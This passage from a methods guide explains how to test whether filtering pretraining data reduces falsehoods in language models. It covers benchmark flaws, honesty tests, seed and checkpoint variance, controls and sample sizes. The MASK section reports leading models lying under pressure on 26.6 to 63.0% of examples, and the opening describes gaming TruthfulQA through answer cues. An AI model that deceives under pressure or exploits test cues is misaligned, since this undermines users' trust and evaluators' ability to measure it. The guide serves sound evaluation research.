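A model can also guess many TruthfulQA answers without reading the questions. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version with the questions hidden. Several wrong options often paraphrase one another, so the odd one out tends to be right.

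Lin and colleagues responded with a version in which each question has one true and one false answer. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* argues that older scores are probably still valid, because nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list. This is fairly weak evidence, since a model that guesses will also do better with two options than with five or six.

The two-option version has its own cues that give away the true answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a basic classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The paper reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Training that only makes a model more likely to say "no" could therefore raise its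 score.

### Newer tests

Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most gave away the answer, leaving 476 of 790. On this smaller set, TruthfulQA-476, their classifier does little better than guessing, and 14 open models rank in nearly the same order as on the full set. TruthfulQA-476 is a better choice than the full two-option version, although its scores are noisier because it has fewer questions.

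Fixed test questions can leak into training text, so Bang and colleagues avoid them. One of their tests generates 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia and counts refusals separately from errors. When the models answered, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 48% of the time and GPT-4o 45%. But Llama refused 83% of the questions and GPT-4o 4%, so Llama answered 9% of all questions correctly and GPT-4o 53%.

Another test uses questions about things that don't exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. Mistral 7B treated 86% of these made-up things as real, compared with 7% for Llama 3.1 405B.

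These tests measure hallucination, which Bang and colleagues define as output inconsistent with the training text or the prompt. By that definition, a model that repeats a hoax from its training text is not hallucinating. The tests can therefore show that a model makes up fewer claims, but not that it has learned fewer false ones from its training text.

### Honesty under pressure

MASK uses 1,500 examples to test whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. To find out what the model believes, Ren and colleagues ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A second model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers given with and without pressure. When people labelled 150 examples, the resulting verdicts matched the automatic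 ones 86.4% of the time.

In early 2025, leading models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do answers on matters where the model has no consistent belief. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were neither honest nor lies.

Scoring honesty as the share of all questions on which a model doesn't lie can make a successful filter look harmful. Suppose a model has a consistent belief on 60 of 100 questions and contradicts that belief on 30% of them, which makes 18 lies. Better training text gives it a consistent belief on 80 questions, and it still contradicts 30%, which makes 24 lies. Its honesty score falls from 82% to 76%, although it is no more likely to contradict a belief it holds. A trainer should therefore also report lies as a share of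 the questions on which the model has a consistent belief.

MASK also has an accuracy score, which compares the model's beliefs with the facts. Better sources should raise this score but may not change the honesty score. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompt. In one of them, the prompt supplies the facts, so knowledge from pretraining matters much less. Reporting the six kinds separately makes sense because Hu and colleagues found that the same bad training answers could lower one part of the score and raise another.

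### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim about the new model | Suitable test | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| It repeats fewer common misconceptions | TruthfulQA with free answers, or TruthfulQA-476 | Evasive answers |
| It invents fewer facts | The tests in *HalluLens* | Refusals |
| It contradicts its own beliefs less | MASK honesty score | Evasion and missing beliefs |
| It absorbed fewer falsehoods from bad sources | New questions about those sources' claims | Copies on other sites |
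| It acts on fewer of those falsehoods | Tasks that depend on the facts | Errors that any extra training would cause |

TruthfulQA is a poor main test for a filter aimed at prolific liars. It tests misconceptions that many honest people repeat, so removing every hoax site might leave the score unchanged. The filter could still have kept out thousands of invented stories that TruthfulQA doesn't cover.

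### What is true and what sounds true

Test results can also depend on how far into training a model is. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, saved throughout pretraining. One test began with correctly labelled claims that were obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge claims that sound false but are true, or the reverse, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

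The test used 287 surprising truths and 277 common misconceptions. Performance did not improve steadily during training. The models repeatedly switched between judging what was true and what sounded true.

The switches can be abrupt. On a related arithmetic test, where the examples form a number pattern that the model may continue instead of calculating, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Averaging the weights of five saved copies reduced the swings on that test but did not remove them. Scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so they would not have revealed the swings.

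A trainer who compares filtered and unfiltered models at a single point might therefore mistake one of these switches for an effect of the filter. Comparing them at several points chosen in advance would reduce this risk. Wen and colleagues designed their prompts to draw out the behavior they were measuring, so results on plainer tests of truthfulness may vary less.

### Correct answers and wrong decisions

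A model can stop repeating a false figure and still act on a number close to it. In the bushfire experiment, the true number of people charged was 24 and the false figure was 183. At two points in training, Tian and Rizoiu asked their models how many people had been charged. They then used a fixed rule to check whether each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The right answer is no in both cases.

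Between the two points, the models trained on false posts went from answering 183 in 22 of 48 replies to 3, but wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86. Fifteen of the original 22 replies had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds, so someone who searched only for 183 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Wrong decisions also rose in models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the gap between them and the models trained on false posts narrowed from 23 to 18. The results therefore don't show that the harm from the false posts grew. But most of the false posts' effect on decisions remained after the number itself had almost disappeared. Models trained on corrected posts ended with 48 wrong decisions.

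Correcting the facts later may not repair a model's decisions either. In one version of the capital-city game, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements in place of true ones, then trained them again on the truth. The models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but they picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that received the same corrections without the earlier false training picked the right card 88.4% of the time.

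The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually do on the web. In that version the corrected models still picked the right card 82.7% of the time.

### A fair control

Tian and Rizoiu's results also show why the comparison model needs nearly identical training. Training a model on false capitals lowered its score on a broad knowledge test by 4.39 points. A matching model trained on true capitals lost almost as much, so the falsehoods accounted for only about 0.31 points of the drop.

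To test a source filter, the trainer should compare it with a control that removes the same amount of text at random. In the example corpus of 1,000 equal-sized sources, the filter removes the 50 worst and the control removes 50 others. The trainer then trains one model on each version of the corpus, with the same settings and number of tokens. If the sources the filter removes mostly cover one subject, such as health, the control should remove a similar amount of health text. Otherwise the filtered model might do worse on health questions because it was trained on less health text.

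The other methods need their own controls. For reweighting, the trainer can randomly reassign the same weights among the sources. For credibility labels, the trainer can shuffle the ratings among sites, so that pages from one site still share a label but the label no longer reflects reliability. This control matters because Gao and colleagues found that random strings worked as well as real addresses, so an improvement over unlabelled text could come from grouping pages by site rather than from the credibility ratings. For a cap on users' votes, the trainer can discard as many votes at random as the cap removes.

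### Questions that only the bad sources answer

The most direct test asks the model about false claims that only the removed sources made. To find these claims, the trainer lists false claims from those sources before training and searches the rest of the corpus for copies, including reworded ones. The questions should cover only claims from sources that the control kept, and they should be open-ended, because a question that contains the claim may suggest the answer.

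Suppose the control model repeats 30% of these falsehoods and the filtered model repeats 5%. The filter has then prevented most of the repetition. If the control model also repeats only 5%, the claims were probably too rare to learn, and removing them made no difference.

The trainer should also ask about true claims from the removed sources, since a drop in correct answers would measure how much true knowledge the model lost through filtering. Some questions should require the model to apply a claim rather than state it, for instance by choosing a treatment or setting a budget. These questions matter particularly for labels, since the belief-depth tests described earlier showed that a model may rarely mention a planted claim but still rely on it.

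To test whether the benefit extends beyond the filtered sources, the trainer can set aside 10 of the 50 bad sources before building the filter and leave their text in both versions of the training data. If the filtered model also repeats fewer falsehoods from those 10, it may have become less likely to repeat falsehoods in general, but if it repeats just as many, the filter has only kept out the ones it removed. For a label or a source rating, the trainer can instead test the model on falsehoods from sites that first appeared after the audit.

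### How many questions

Small differences on a test of 817 questions are mostly noise. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With 817 questions and scores near 50%, this is 1.75 points. For the difference between two models it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{817}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

A difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points. A filter that really adds 5 points would pass this threshold only about half the time.

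A trainer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *δ* needs more questions. Using the sample-size method set out by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a difference of 2 points requires

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}800$$

questions per model, which is 12 times as many as TruthfulQA has.

That calculation treats the two scores as unrelated. If both models answer the same questions, the trainer can compare them question by question. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and only those on which they differ add noise. If *d* is the share on which exactly one model is right, the number needed falls to roughly

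$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}$$

| Share of questions on which the models differ | Differences within noise, 817 questions | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no relation between their answers) | under 4.9 points | 9,800 |
| 25% | under 3.4 points | 4,900 |
| 10% | under 2.2 points | 2,000 |

Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that pairing typically halves the variance, as in the middle row. Two models that share nearly all their training text may agree more often than a typical pair in that study.

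Repeating each question also helps if a model's answers vary between attempts. Wang estimates that on a test of 164 programming problems, a difference must be at least 11 points to stand out from noise without pairing, and at least 8 with it. Averaging repeated answers in addition to pairing lowers the minimum to between 2 and 4 points. Repetition is unnecessary when a test only compares the probabilities of fixed answers, because those don't vary between attempts.

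Several questions about one falsehood provide less evidence than the same number about different falsehoods. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, which treats every question as independent. If a trainer asks ten questions about each of 100 hoaxes, and results on the same hoax have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

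The trainer should also choose the main test in advance. If there is no real effect, ten independent tests still have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant.

### How many training runs

Testing a model on more questions can't remove the variation between training runs. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a model on false bushfire posts, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the text. The copies gave very different numbers of false reports.

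Suppose a model's score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. With *m* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is at least √(2/*m*) points, however many questions the test has. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.7, so the trainer needs at least four runs of each version, and more in practice because the questions also add noise. That many runs are practical with small models, but the results may not hold for large ones.

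The trainer needs both several runs and many independent questions. Wang points out that several runs on the same questions show how much a score varies between runs, but not how much it would change with different questions. Comparing two control runs with each other is a useful check, since any difference between them can't come from the filter.
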